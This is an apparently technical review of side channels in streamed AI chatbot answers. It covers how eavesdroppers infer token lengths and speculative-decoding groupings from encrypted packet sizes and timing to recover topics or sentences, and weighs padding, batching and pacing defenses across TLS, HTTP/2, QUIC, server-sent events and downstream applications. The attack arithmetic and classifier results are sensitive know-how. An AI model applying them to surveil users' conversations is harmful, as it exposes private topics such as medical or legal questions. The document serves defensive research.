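# Side-channel defenses for streamed AI answers: obstacles to changing protocols, and application-layer alternatives

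## How a streamed answer leaks through encryption

A side channel is information that leaks through the size or timing of messages even though encryption hides their content. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have one because they send an answer in pieces while the language model is still producing it. Anyone watching the connection can record each piece's length and arrival time. Researchers have used these measurements to identify the topic of a conversation and, in favourable cases, to recover whole sentences. The companies that run the models, known as providers, learned of the problem in early 2024. Several have since added low-overhead measures to disguise what they send, but defenses built into the underlying transport remain rare.

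### Tokens, streaming and events

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) uses the example reply "I need more details about your rash." The tokenizer attaches the space before a word to that word and treats the full stop as a separate token, so the reply's eight tokens are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1 characters long. Providers do not keep their tokenizers secret, because customers of their programming interfaces (APIs) need them.

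Generation goes step by step. Given a prompt *P* and the tokens already written, the model computes a probability for every possible next token,

p(rᵢ | P, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

picks one, appends it and starts again. Each step depends on the last, so a long answer takes a while: at 50 tokens a second, 500 tokens take ten seconds. Few people want to look at a blank screen for that long. Streaming, which means sending the answer in pieces while the model is still producing it, puts the first words in front of the user almost at once. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, a study of leaks in live services, call it essential for a responsive product, and Microsoft gives much the same reason in its public account of the problem.

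Most model services stream text as server-sent events (SSE), a web format in which the server keeps one long HTTP response open and pushes messages down it. WHATWG's *Server-sent events*, the part of the HTML standard that defines the format, has the server put each message on a line that begins with "data:". In a model service an event, meaning one such message, is usually a small JSON object with one or more tokens inside. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* prints some from the network company's own model-hosting service. Without the random padding that Cloudflare added as a defense, one of them reads:

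`data: {"response":" is"}`

Only the characters between the last pair of quotation marks change from one event to the next. The rest of each event is a fixed-length wrapper.

### What the length reveals

Before an event leaves the server, Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web connections, encrypts it. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, gives the current specification. TLS sends data in encrypted units called records, and an eavesdropper can see how long each record is. The ciphers in common use today, such as AES-GCM and ChaCha20, transform data byte for byte and do not round its length up. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, put the consequence in one line:

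size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. Block ciphers in their older modes pad each message to a multiple of, say, 16 bytes, which would often make a two-letter and a four-letter token look alike. Modern encryption has lost that accidental blur. McDonald and Bar Or do not count this as a cryptographic weakness in TLS, since the content stays secret and the attack uses only what the protocol leaves in view.

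An example from Cloudflare shows that the subtraction is simple. The company sent a Llama 2 model the prompt "tell me something about portugal" and recorded the encrypted reply. The first packet was 95 bytes long and carried the four-letter token "Port". The second was 93 bytes and carried the two-letter token "ug". Each packet therefore contained 91 bytes besides the token, and subtracting 91 from the length of any later packet gives the length of its token. A 97-byte packet, for example, holds a six-character token.

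An eavesdropper who cannot read "Port" needs another way to find the 91-byte overhead. Weiss and colleagues suggest either opening an account with the same service and inspecting its traffic, or assuming that the smallest packet in a long answer holds a single character, such as a comma. In Cloudflare's case, that packet would measure 92 bytes.

The same arithmetic works on other formats. In early 2024, ChatGPT sent the whole answer so far with every new token, so the difference in size between consecutive messages gave the token's length. When Zhang and colleagues recorded DeepSeek's chatbot, it added a fixed 102 bytes to each token. DeepSeek's API added 264 bytes per token and sometimes put several tokens in one packet. An 804-byte packet must hold three tokens, because the added bytes account for 3 × 264 = 792, leaving 12 characters for the tokens themselves. The eavesdropper then learns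 the number of tokens and their total length, but not the length of each one.

### What the timing reveals

If every generation step took the same time and produced one token, arrival times would reveal very little. But many services speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead, or the service uses a method that needs less computation, such as looking up likely continuations in a store of text. The main model then checks the whole draft in one pass and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag et al., 2024) cites speedups of two to five times with no loss of accuracy.

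A good draft yields several tokens in one step, while a bad one yields only one. Drafts tend to succeed where the text is predictable, such as at the end of a stock phrase, and to fail where it isn't. The number of tokens produced at each step (1, 3, 2, 1 and so on) therefore depends on what the model is writing.

Zhang and colleagues saw such groups in two forms at DeepSeek, whose models use a related technique called multi-token prediction. The chatbot sent one token per packet, so a group appeared as a burst of packets followed by a short silence. The API sent each group as a single packet at steady intervals, so the packet's length reflected the group's size. Variation in the model's speed can thus reach an eavesdropper as variation in packet size, which congestion and server load disturb much less than they disturb arrival times.

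To test how distinctive the groups are, Wei and colleagues put each of 50 medical questions to a small model twice and compared the sequences of group sizes by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two sequences have the same shape. Two runs of the same question scored between 0.9 and 1, and runs of different questions between 0.4 and 0.8. A classifier using these sequences identified the question with more than 75% accuracy under each of four speculative-decoding schemes, compared with 2% for guessing. The eavesdropper in that test had all 50 questions in advance. With stand-in questions to train on, accuracy dropped to between 20% and 40%. The finding still matters for defenses because making every token look equally long does not hide how many tokens arrived together.

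### Who can watch

The eavesdropper only needs to copy packets travelling between the user and the service. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network, someone controlling a compromised router, the internet provider, or a state agency working at the provider could do this. Microsoft worries most about governments that might look for conversations on protest, banned material, elections or journalism.

An observer of the encrypted traffic sees the size and time of every record and the network addresses at each end, which usually identify the service. The prompt is usually sent as one encrypted message, which reveals little beyond its total length. The answer reveals more about the prompt because it covers the same subject and often repeats the question. The observer can also collect training data for an attack by signing up for the same service, asking it thousands of questions and storing the traffic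 alongside the text.

Many people use a model through a downstream application, which someone else has built on the provider's API. This involves two connections, one from the provider to the application's server and one from that server to the user's device. A neighbour on the Wi-Fi sees only the user-facing connection. If the provider disguises its API traffic, the disguise protects that connection only if the application's server preserves it.

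### The attack that started the concern

Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University were the first to reconstruct text from token lengths. Of the fifteen services in their published list, ten leaked the lengths, three possibly did, and two, Google's Bard and GitHub's Copilot, did not.

Many sentences can fit the same sequence of lengths. For example, by the researchers' count of English nouns, there are nearly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ____ and a ____" with a four-letter noun followed by a five-letter noun. The researchers narrowed the possibilities by treating the task as translation from a sequence of numbers into English.

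Their program first splits the sequence of token lengths into rough sentences. A token of length 1 is almost certainly punctuation, because even the word "a" includes a leading space, so the program splits the sequence at those tokens and merges any stretch of fewer than ten tokens with the next. One language model, fine-tuned for the purpose, then predicts the text of the opening segment, and another predicts each later segment using the previous prediction as context. Each model runs several times, and the program keeps the output with the highest confidence score. The researchers took about 570,000 general enquiries from UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues with GPT-4, and trained on all but 10,000 kept for validation and 10,000 for testing. Training on the victim assistant's own style greatly improved the attack, because assistants open with stock phrases that the model learned.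 A version trained on ordinary web text succeeded 5% of the time.

The researchers converted each original segment and its reconstruction into vectors that represent meaning, and counted the reconstruction as a success if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. They checked this threshold with 100 people, most of whom agreed that reconstructions above it revealed the content or topic. Matches just above the threshold are loose. For example, a reconstruction about foods that help with weight loss counted as a success, at 0.53, although the original sentence was about foods that help with mental focus.

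By that standard, the attack inferred the topic of 52.7% of first segments and reconstructed 27% almost exactly, with a similarity above 0.9. Both figures cover first segments only, although the abstract presents them as shares of an assistant's responses, and Wei and colleagues likewise cite about 27% of outputs. Over whole answers, the success rate was 38% and the near-exact share was about 9%.

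Cloudflare's post gives slightly higher numbers, 29% and 55%, which come from the preprint that Weiss and colleagues posted in March 2024. The version published that August describes an extra precaution, removing test prompts that closely resembled training prompts, so its figures are the ones to use.

Results on captured traffic varied with how each service grouped its tokens. The attack succeeded on 53% of opening segments from OpenAI's marketplace of custom chatbots and 38% from ChatGPT in the browser, at hours when the servers were not grouping tokens. It succeeded on 41% from Microsoft's Copilot, although the attack model had been trained only on GPT-4's answers. The rate was 17.7% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Success also fell from 53% to 28% when prompts covered unfamiliar topics outside UltraChat's range.

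Cloudflare's engineers reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and other models. They also objected that the eavesdropper has no way to check a guess. That is fair for any single sentence but somewhat too strong in general. Zhang and colleagues later found that their attack model was markedly less confident when it had started from the wrong topic, which gives an eavesdropper some hint of which guesses to discard.

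### Precision, recall and AUPRC

An eavesdropper can look for dissidents by the topic of their conversations, without knowing the wording of any answer. So instead of reconstructing answers, McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to decide whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. Two measures of such a classifier's performance are *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and *recall*, the share of conversations on the topic that it flags.

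High precision is hard to achieve when a topic is rare. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million concern the topic, and that an eavesdropper's classifier catches 50 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Its recall is 50%, but it also flags roughly 10,000 unrelated conversations, so its precision is only about 0.5%.

A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the eavesdropper flags those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more targets but usually causes more false alarms. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold produces a curve, and the *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) summarizes it in one number. A perfect classifier scores 100%, while random guessing scores about the same as the share of targets in the test data. McDonald and Bar Or put that chance level at 50%; they recorded up to 10,000 conversations on the target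 topic for each model and 11,716 on other subjects.

An AUPRC from evenly mixed data can greatly overstate the threat an attack poses in practice, or hide how much the result depends on the threshold. So McDonald and Bar Or also projected precision for a case where one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic. The attack on OpenAI's o1-mini had an AUPRC of 98.9%, but its projected precision fell from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall.

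The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because a single false alarm among the test's roughly 2,340 background recordings, a fifth of the background set, would produce it. By the same reasoning, a projected precision of 100% means that the test contained no false alarms. A test of that size would probably miss a true false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, which would cut precision at 20% recall to about 17%. Microsoft describes the figures as projections limited by the amount of data. They are good evidence that the signal exists, but weaker evidence of how many innocent users a real surveillance system would flag.

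### Where a defense can sit

A protocol-level defense hides the signal by changing either the transport or the streaming format. In the transport, TLS or a protocol alongside it could pad records to a standard length without involving the application. In the streaming format, a redesigned event or a new rule for how clients reassemble the text would work once both servers and clients had adopted it.

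The application can also use application-layer measures, which change what it sends and when, within the format it already uses and without changing the existing transports. The server might add a padding field of meaningless text to disguise each event's length. It might send several tokens in one event (batching), or release events on a schedule that does not depend on when the model produced the tokens (pacing). It might also send empty dummy events, which the client discards.

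The literature does not consistently label padding as a protocol change or an application-layer defense. Zhang and colleagues class it among defenses that work by "modifying the streaming protocol", and they warn that a non-standard field can cause problems in production, but in their conclusion they call for "application-layer defenses, such as padding mechanisms". Either label can fit, depending on the client. Most JSON-reading software skips fields it does not recognise, and Cloudflare reported that its padding field required no change to client code. For such clients, padding is an application-layer measure. For a client that rejects unknown fields, padding is a format change, and the client must be updated before the server can send the field.

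Zhang and colleagues also divide defenses into active ones, which a provider adds on purpose, and passive ones, which result from the API's ordinary behaviour. Batching appears in both categories, since a provider may group tokens to confuse eavesdroppers or merely to send fewer messages. Anyone can check whether an old client still works, but an outsider cannot tell from the traffic why a provider batches tokens.

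## What TLS, HTTP, QUIC and server-sent events already allow

A provider can disguise its events without a new protocol. The application writes an answer as a series of events, HTTP carries them, and TLS or a newer transport called QUIC encrypts them. TLS 1.3, HTTP/2 and QUIC, all standardised by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), each let a sender add meaningless bytes, as does the server-sent events format, standardised by WHATWG. This padding can disguise the length of events, but hiding their timing also requires something to control when data is sent.

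### TLS record padding

Before encryption, a TLS 1.3 record holds the content, then one byte giving the content's type, then padding made of any number of zero bytes, or none. The length in the record's unencrypted header counts the padding along with everything else. The receiver decrypts the record and scans backwards from the end to the first nonzero byte, which is the type. Because the padding is encrypted too, an eavesdropper who sees the total length cannot tell how much of it is padding.

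With its closing blank line, the Cloudflare event that carries the token " is" takes up 26 bytes. The type byte and the 16 bytes that common ciphers add to detect tampering bring the encrypted part to 43 bytes, not counting HTTP's own framing. The same event with " Portuguese" would be 51 bytes. If the server adds 37 zero bytes to the first and 29 to the second, both come to 80. Over an answer of 500 tokens, padding on this scale adds less than 20 kilobytes.

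A server can pad TLS 1.3 records without negotiating with the user's browser or requiring an update to it, because every conforming receiver already strips padding. A sender can also transmit a record with padding and no content, the TLS counterpart of a dummy event. Rescorla suggests using such records as cover traffic where the presence of activity is itself sensitive. Both features require TLS 1.3. A TLS 1.2 connection that uses a modern cipher has no record padding.

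Padding does not change when a record is sent. Empty records could fill the gaps between tokens, but the application or another program would have to schedule them. In an appendix on traffic analysis, Rescorla acknowledges that TLS has no specific defense against it, only a padding mechanism for applications to use. Rescorla also predicts that robust defenses will hurt performance by adding delays and traffic.

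The TLS standard also leaves open how much to pad. Rescorla calls the choice "a complex topic" beyond the specification's scope, and adds that where an application protocol has its own padding, it may be better to pad there. Later documents may define a padding policy or a way for one side to request one. The 2018 edition set no policy, and neither does the edition that replaced it in July 2026, more than two years after the first attack on chatbots. The standard does require implementations to pad TLS's own encrypted handshake messages, because their length could reveal who is connecting.

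The difference makes sense because TLS defines what a handshake contains but not what an application sends, and the right amount of padding depends on the content. Suppose a TLS library rounded the plaintext of every record up to a multiple of 32 bytes. In Cloudflare's format, the wrapper and the type byte take up 24 bytes, so a token of up to eight characters would fit in 32 bytes and a longer one would need 64. An eavesdropper would learn which tokens were longer than eight characters. With 64-byte blocks, every token of up to 40 characters would look the same. These limits would be different for a service with a different wrapper.

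### Padding in HTTP/2 and QUIC

HTTP/2 splits requests and responses into frames, and DATA frames carry the body of a response. According to O'Reilly's *HTTP/2 Frames*, a flag in the frame's header marks it as padded. A padded frame has an extra byte giving the length of the padding, which goes at the end. That byte can hold values up to 255, so padding adds between 1 and 256 bytes to a frame. The sender's HTTP library adds the padding, and the receiver's library removes it. Libraries do not necessarily pad unless told to. In Socketry's *module Padded*, part of a Ruby library, the padding size is an optional setting that is empty by default.

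The HTTP/2 specification discourages relying on its padding, which is meant to blunt particular attacks within HTTP, such as those where an attacker mixes chosen text with a secret and watches how well the two compress together. General-purpose padding belongs in TLS, and padding in both places could even be counterproductive. The specification also warns against two common methods. Random padding with a predictable distribution protects very little, because an attacker can observe more frames and average out the noise. Padding to a fixed size still leaks information whenever the content's size crosses the boundary, as in the 32-byte example.

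These warnings predate ChatGPT, but they apply to the random-length padding fields that some providers have since adopted. The warning about randomness applies less strongly to individual words, because an eavesdropper sees each token of a private answer only once. Averaging therefore recovers a word's length less easily than it would if the same message were sent repeatedly. Identifying the topic is easier, because a classifier can combine weak evidence from hundreds of tokens.

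QUIC combines transport and encryption in one protocol and carries HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP. The IETF's *QUIC* defines a PADDING frame as a single zero byte. To add 37 bytes of padding, a sender puts 37 of these frames into the packet before encrypting it. As with TLS, the sender's software decides how many to use, and the receiver has to accept them. The IETF says the frame provides only "some ability to obscure the length" and warns that packet timing may also leak information.

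Dummy traffic can also resemble an attack. An attacker can try to exhaust a server by sending it huge numbers of small or empty frames, each of which takes a little work to process. HTTP/2 therefore allows a receiver to close a connection that shows suspicious activity, and the IETF tells QUIC implementers to treat too many unproductive packets as a sign of attack. A modest number of dummies should pass unnoticed, but a provider cannot be sure that every client and proxy will tolerate the same amount.

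### What an event stream will tolerate

Server-sent events have no official padding feature, but their parsing rules make one easy to improvise. In WHATWG's grammar, an event consists of any number of comments and fields, closed by a blank line. A comment is a line that starts with a colon. A field is a name, normally followed by a colon and a value. Clients act on four field names, which are "data", "event", "id" and "retry", and ignore comments and all other fields. A conforming client therefore takes only the last of these lines as content:

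```
: qzkvwmxj
pad: rtyplkmn
data: {"response":" is"}
```

A comment followed by a blank line, with no data, delivers nothing to the application, so it can serve as a dummy event. Servers already send comments to keep connections alive. WHATWG suggests sending one about every 15 seconds to stop old proxies from dropping idle connections. The documentation for Rocket, a web framework, describes the same use and says that most clients, including EventSource, the SSE reader built into browsers, never show comments to the application.

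Model clients often cannot use EventSource, however, because it can only make a simple GET request, while model APIs generally expect the prompt in the body of a POST request. Developers instead read the response with general-purpose HTTP functions and split it into events with a separate parser, sometimes one they wrote themselves. A carelessly written parser may treat every non-empty line as if it started with "data: ", remove the first six characters and pass the rest to a JSON reader. This causes an error at the first comment. OpenRouter, a company that offers many providers' models through one API, sends comments to keep slow connections open. Its documentation warns that some clients do not follow the SSE standard and fail when they parse those comments as JSON.

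Even with a well-behaved client, the server can still expose an event's length. TLS treats application data as a stream of bytes that it may split across records or merge into one, according to the passage of the 2018 standard that Perrin (2019) quotes in *RFC Errata*. If a web framework writes the comment first and the event a moment later, the two may leave in separate records, and the second will reveal the event's true length. Compression can also remove most of the padding, because it shrinks a long run of the same letter to almost nothing. A server that compresses its stream therefore has to pad with random text. TLS avoids this problem because it adds its padding after compression.

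Comments have another weakness when one service relays another's stream. A conforming parser discards comments, so a downstream application that reads the provider's stream with such a parser never receives the padding and cannot pass it on. A padding field inside the JSON reaches the application's code, although that code may still drop it.

### The case for a protocol-level fix

A fix in a lower layer, such as TLS, looks attractive because an application-layer measure covers only the messages its developers thought of. A provider might pad the text of answers but overlook tool calls, which are the structured messages a model outputs to request a search or run a program. It might also overlook error messages, images and the user's uploads. TLS handles all of these as bytes, so it could pad every one, in both directions.

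If a widely used TLS library turned on padding by default, it would also pad traffic from servers whose developers don't know about the token-length side channel. Many of those servers belong to downstream applications, whose connections to users the AI provider cannot pad. The receiving TLS library removes the padding before any SSE parser runs, so even parsers that mishandle SSE comments would keep working.

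The case is strong for record lengths. TLS 1.3 clients already accept padded records, so someone only has to choose how much padding to add and turn it on. The case is weaker for timing and for the grouping of tokens. A TLS library that receives three tokens in one write can pad the record to the same length as others in its size class. But to hide when the group arrived, it would have to delay data or send empty records on a schedule, and it has no information about how long a user is willing to wait. Research systems such as NetShaper impose a schedule from outside the application, which adds delay and uses more bandwidth.

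### Missing defaults

With no recommended padding policy, developers of TLS libraries have made different choices. Jeliński (2022) reported in *TLS1.3 record padding*, a message to the Java developers' mailing list, that Java's library padded every TLS 1.3 record with exactly 16 zeros. This hides nothing, because an eavesdropper who already subtracts a constant from each record's length only has to subtract 16 more. Jeliński proposed removing the zeros to save bandwidth and processing. Xuelei replied in favor of letting users set the amount and pointed to an open request for that feature.

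OpenSSL, one of the most widely used TLS libraries, gives the developer more control. According to Jeliński, an application can supply a function that chooses the padding for each record, or set a block length so that the library pads every record to a multiple of it. GnuTLS also has padding functions, but no global setting to turn padding on. When a user asked for one, Ueno (2025), in *enabling padding for TLS 1.3*, replied that each application must call the functions itself, and agreed that a configuration setting might be a good addition. An administrator therefore cannot turn on padding in a program that uses GnuTLS unless the program's developers have provided for it.

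Captures from live services suggest that model providers have made little use of these options. Simple subtraction exposed token lengths at Cloudflare and DeepSeek. It would have failed if TLS had been rounding lengths up, so those services must have left record padding off or, as in Java, added the same amount every time. The captures come from 2024 and 2025 and don't show whether the rest of the web uses padding.

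JavaScript running in a web page cannot ask the browser to pad TLS records. The server can still pad the answer without the browser's help, but to hide the length of a prompt, a web chatbot has to add padding to the content of the request.

### Connections that end halfway

Large services commonly use a content-delivery network, a company with servers around the world that answers users from nearby. The user's TLS connection ends at one of these servers, which decrypts the traffic and sends it to the provider over a second connection. Rescorla requires such an intermediary to act as a full TLS server towards the user and a full TLS client towards the provider, and notes that the security analysis of TLS covers each connection separately.

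Record padding therefore protects only one connection. If a provider pads its TLS records, the delivery network removes the padding when it decrypts them, then applies its own settings to the connection with the user. Padding inside an event is part of the content, so an ordinary delivery network forwards it. A provider that uses such a network can change its events without permission, but may need the network's agreement to change the TLS settings on the user-facing connection. A large delivery network could also help defenders by turning on record padding, which would cover every service behind it.

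In 2014, HTTP/2's designers debated the duties of intermediaries and decided to recommend, but not require, that proxies keep the padding on DATA frames. Martin Thomson, an editor of the protocol, explained that a proxy sometimes has good reason to change the padding. It might add some to make responses from two servers behind it look alike, or to stop anyone from using length to match traffic entering and leaving the proxy.

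Roy Fielding, one of the editors of the HTTP standard, was more concerned with proxies that decrypt data, divide it into new frames and encrypt it again. Fielding wrote that if the content determines where such a proxy divides the frames, "all bets are off". Fielding was willing to add a line saying that secure proxies should avoid this, but thought TLS was the better place for it. A reply in the thread, *Re: h2 padding*, objected even to adding that line, arguing that fast, reliable networking code is hard enough to write without a rule that the pattern of writes must reveal nothing about the content.

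A streaming model server does what Fielding warned about, since each write carries whatever the model has just produced. The objection in the reply helps explain the reluctance to handle this in the lower layers. Poul-Henning Kamp, a FreeBSD developer, doubted that anyone knew which layer should be responsible for padding, and worried about what would happen if the application, the proxies, HTTP/2 and TLS were all involved. He wanted padding removed from HTTP/2 frames. Part of his argument is dated because it relied on more than half of HTTP traffic being unencrypted at the time.

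HTTP also allows proxies and other intermediaries to collect a whole response before forwarding any of it, and many do. A stream of server-sent events may never end, so the client could wait forever. To prevent this, *Incremental Forwarding of HTTP Messages* (Oku, Pauly and Thomson, 2026) defines an "Incremental" header that a sender can use to ask intermediaries to forward data as it arrives. Intermediaries that do not recognize the header will ignore it, and those that do may still refuse the request, for example because they have to inspect the complete message for safety.

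Oku and colleagues also let an intermediary hold a small amount of data, up to a limit in bytes or time, to reduce the overhead of handling many tiny packets. This buffering affects privacy in ways a provider cannot control. It may merge several events into one record, which incidentally hides individual token lengths. It can also disrupt a pacing schedule or separate an event from its padding. The provider would have to measure traffic on the user's side of the intermediary to find out which of these happens.

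The header's history suggests how slowly such repairs arrive. In October 2008, Fallows (2008) commented on the draft SSE specification that proxies might buffer parts of a response, because they could legitimately assume that the browser needed all of it. The IETF's steering group approved the "Incremental" header more than 17 years later, on 2 March 2026 (IESG, 2026). The delay partly reflects a lack of urgency, since developers already had workarounds and encryption kept many proxies from interfering with the stream. A header that intermediaries may ignore is also a much smaller change than a new padding policy for every TLS connection.

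Old equipment also constrains TLS. Every encrypted TLS 1.3 record carries the version number of TLS 1.2 and the label "application data", whatever it contains, because network devices built for earlier versions might otherwise mishandle it. The record's real type is encrypted, which helps padding because a padded record looks to devices on the path like a longer ordinary record.

QUIC cannot be disguised in the same way, because it runs over UDP, a basic internet protocol that some networks block. In 2016 measurements, 3% to 5% of networks blocked all UDP traffic. Web clients on those networks fall back to TLS over TCP, the older transport, and lose any defense that exists only in QUIC. An internet provider or a state that wanted to watch conversations could block UDP to force this fallback.

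### How DNS got a padding policy

The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into network addresses, has a similar problem. Even when DNS queries and responses are encrypted, their length can hint at the name inside. In 2016 the IETF's RFC 7830 added a padding option to the DNS message format but, like the TLS standard, left open how much padding to use. RFC 8467 added that guidance for DNS in 2018. It recommends that clients pad queries to a multiple of 128 bytes and that servers pad responses to a multiple of 468 bytes. A client that includes the padding option in its query also asks for a padded response.

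Padding sizes are easier to choose for DNS than for TLS. DNS messages are mostly short and all serve one purpose, so two block sizes can suit nearly everyone. A TLS library uses the same code for video, software updates and chat, and a block size that hides the length of a token would do nothing to disguise a film.

Streamed answers are more like DNS in this respect, because their events are short and similar and a few providers produce most of them. Those providers could agree on a block size for events, much as the IETF did for DNS, and carry the padding in a field or a comment without waiting for a new version of TLS. Padding would leave more visible than it does in DNS, however, because a DNS query normally gets one response, while a model's answer arrives as hundreds of events. An eavesdropper could still count those events and time the gaps between them.

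## Surveys of live services and the applications built on them

In late 2025 two research teams published measurements of how much live model services leak. Zhang and colleagues compared the ways companies deploy chatbots and found that an application often removes its provider's defense before the answer reaches the user. McDonald and Bar Or ran one attack against 28 models before most vendors had responded to the leak.

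### Seven types of deployment

Zhang and colleagues examined dozens of applications and sorted them by who runs the model and whether people reach it through a chatbot or an API. They count seven types, although their list has eight rows, two of them for chatbots whose upstream service pads its output. With those two merged, the types are:

| Deployment | Examples | Defense on the user's connection |
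|---|---|---|
| Large vendor's own chatbot | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Batching and padding |
| Large vendor's API | The APIs for the same models | About two tokens per packet |
| Chatbot built on a large vendor's API | Harvey (for lawyers), Glass Health (for doctors) | None |
| Open-model company's own chatbot | DeepSeek, Silicon Flow | None |
| Open-model company's API | DeepSeek, Silicon Flow | One to three tokens per packet |
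| Chatbot built on a padded service | Applications on Cloudflare, LMArena | None |
| API on self-hosted software | FastChat | Token groups of varying size |

Only the large vendors' own chatbots had what Zhang and colleagues considered a full defense. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini grouped their tokens and padded the result, so an eavesdropper saw only packets of several thousand bytes. Zhang's team attacked the other types but not this one, and McDonald and Bar Or queried APIs. Neither team tested how much an eavesdropper could still learn from the number and timing of those large packets.

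The survey's account of the APIs was already slightly out of date. Zhang and colleagues knew of no company except Cloudflare that padded API traffic, but McDonald and Bar Or date OpenAI's fix to August 2025, two months before the survey. Zhang and colleagues also don't estimate how many people use each type of deployment.

### How an application undoes its provider's defense

A downstream application has one connection to the provider and another to the user, and the provider controls only the first. For example, the reply "I need more details about your rash." has eight tokens, which are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1 characters long, counting spaces. If the provider sends tokens in pairs, the four events contain 6, 13, 11 and 6 characters of text. Someone watching the provider's connection to the application can't tell whether the first six characters are split 1 + 5 or 3 + 3. If the provider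 also adds a random padding field, the observer can't even be sure that the first event contains six characters of text.

The application's server then decrypts the stream, takes the text out of the JSON and ignores the padding. It writes the text into a new stream for the user's browser. The provider's defense works as intended up to the application's server, but if that server sends one token at a time, the lengths 1, 5, 5, 8 and so on are visible again on the user's Wi-Fi.

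Some developers split the text up because an answer that arrives in clumps looks jerky on screen. The *smoothStream* page in the documentation for AI SDK, Vercel's toolkit for building AI applications, describes a function that holds the model's output and releases it one word at a time, 10 milliseconds apart by default. Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, also has a smoothStream function for this purpose. Developers have to switch these functions on, and the documentation doesn't show how many do.

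Such a function exposes the length of each word, and it may not hide which words arrived together. At 50 tokens a second, a model takes 40 milliseconds to produce a pair of tokens. If each token is a word, the function sends two words 10 milliseconds apart and then nothing for about 30 milliseconds, so an eavesdropper would see the pairs.

The same AI SDK function could also help because it lets a developer release text one line at a time, which amounts to batching. It also skips the delay when the user has switched to another browser tab, so it can evidently run in the browser, where it changes only what appears on the screen. An application could send large batches over the network and smooth them out on the user's device, but the user would have to wait for each batch to fill.

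### What re-streaming does to topic recovery

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the topic of a conversation from its traffic. Their medical prompts, built from the synthetic patient records in DDXPlus, described a patient's symptoms and asked which disease on a list fitted best. Their legal prompts came from LEDGAR, a collection of contract clauses. Each set had ten possible topics, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

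The dataset contained about 10,000 conversations from DeepSeek and about 5,000 from the other services, with a tenth kept for testing. The classifier was a small neural network that took about ten minutes to train on one graphics card. Its input was the number of tokens in each group, either alone or together with the length of the text.

| Service | Medical, both signals | Legal, both signals | Medical, group sizes only | Legal, group sizes only |
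|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o API | 73.0% | 80.7% | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| Chatbot built on GPT | 92.0% | 89.2% | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek API | 93.7% | 88.7% | 72.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek chatbot | 98.2% | 92.9% | 73.3% | 54.5% |
| Simulated API | 87.4% | 85.6% | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| Simulated chatbot | 91.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% | 64.9% |

The clearest comparison is between the two GPT rows. The researchers built the chatbot themselves with Next.js, a popular web framework. On medical questions, the classifier was wrong 27% of the time with the API's traffic and 8% of the time with the chatbot's. Group sizes were useless in both cases, because 98% of the API's packets held exactly two tokens. The difference therefore comes from the text lengths, which were visible for each token in the chatbot's traffic but only for each pair of tokens in the API's.

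DeepSeek's groups of one to three tokens were far more informative, because their size depended on the text. Packets with three tokens, for example, often marked the start of a new line or section. So DeepSeek's API leaked almost as much as its chatbot, even though the API also batched tokens.

Few vendors offered padding, so for the simulated rows the researchers added it to vLLM, an open-source program for running models, and used the modified program to serve Qwen3-32B. The simulated chatbot application removed the padding before the text reached the connection under observation, so its 91.6% does not mean that an eavesdropper defeated the padding. The two simulated services also used different settings for speculative decoding, so the gap between them is not purely an effect of re-streaming.

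Even the GPT comparison may be flawed, because Zhang and colleagues measured packets, and one packet can carry several TLS records, each with its length unencrypted. McDonald and Bar Or measured records and estimated about one token per event for DeepSeek's V3 model and several OpenAI models, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw groups of up to three tokens from V3 and pairs from GPT-4o. The services may have changed between the two studies. But if each token had its own record, an eavesdropper could have read every length from the API traffic too, and the API's 73.0% would understate the leak. Re-streaming would still defeat padding, because the application removes it whether the observer measures packets or records.

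Another weakness is that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt part of their data from the text the API returned instead of taking it all from captured packets, so that part has none of the delays and disorder of a real network. They tested the effect of this by deleting and reordering packets in simulation, and most results held up. For medical questions to the GPT-based chatbot, though, accuracy fell to 44% with 7% of packets missing and was back at 70% with 10% missing. Losing more packets should not make the attack more accurate, so single figures from these experiments probably have a sizeable margin of error.

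In a larger legal test, the researchers used 80,000 conversations spread very unevenly across 100 topics, at a cost of $1,000 in API fees. Accuracy was 92% for the chatbot and 80% for the API, about the same as with ten topics, perhaps because the classifier had much more data to learn from. Every conversation still belonged to a topic that the eavesdropper had prepared for. That assumption is reasonable for an application for contract lawyers, whose users all ask about contracts, but much less reasonable for a general chatbot.

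### Why applications rarely restore the defense

To protect the user-facing connection, the developer of a downstream application has to hold back several tokens, add padding and change the data the browser expects. According to Zhang and colleagues, neither Next.js nor FastChat, a framework made for language models, supports this. Most developers therefore ship a chatbot that sends each piece of text as it comes.

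Adding a defense to a web chatbot takes a modest amount of work. The developer normally writes the code at both ends of the user-facing connection, so the change would not break anyone else's client. But web frameworks don't provide a defense by default, just as TLS libraries don't pad records by default. A framework such as Next.js could add one in an ordinary update.

APIs face a different obstacle, which is compatibility. Many companies copy the format of OpenAI's API so that customers can switch providers without rewriting their software. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn about non-standard padding fields, and they consider compatibility to be often a bigger problem than the cost of making the change.

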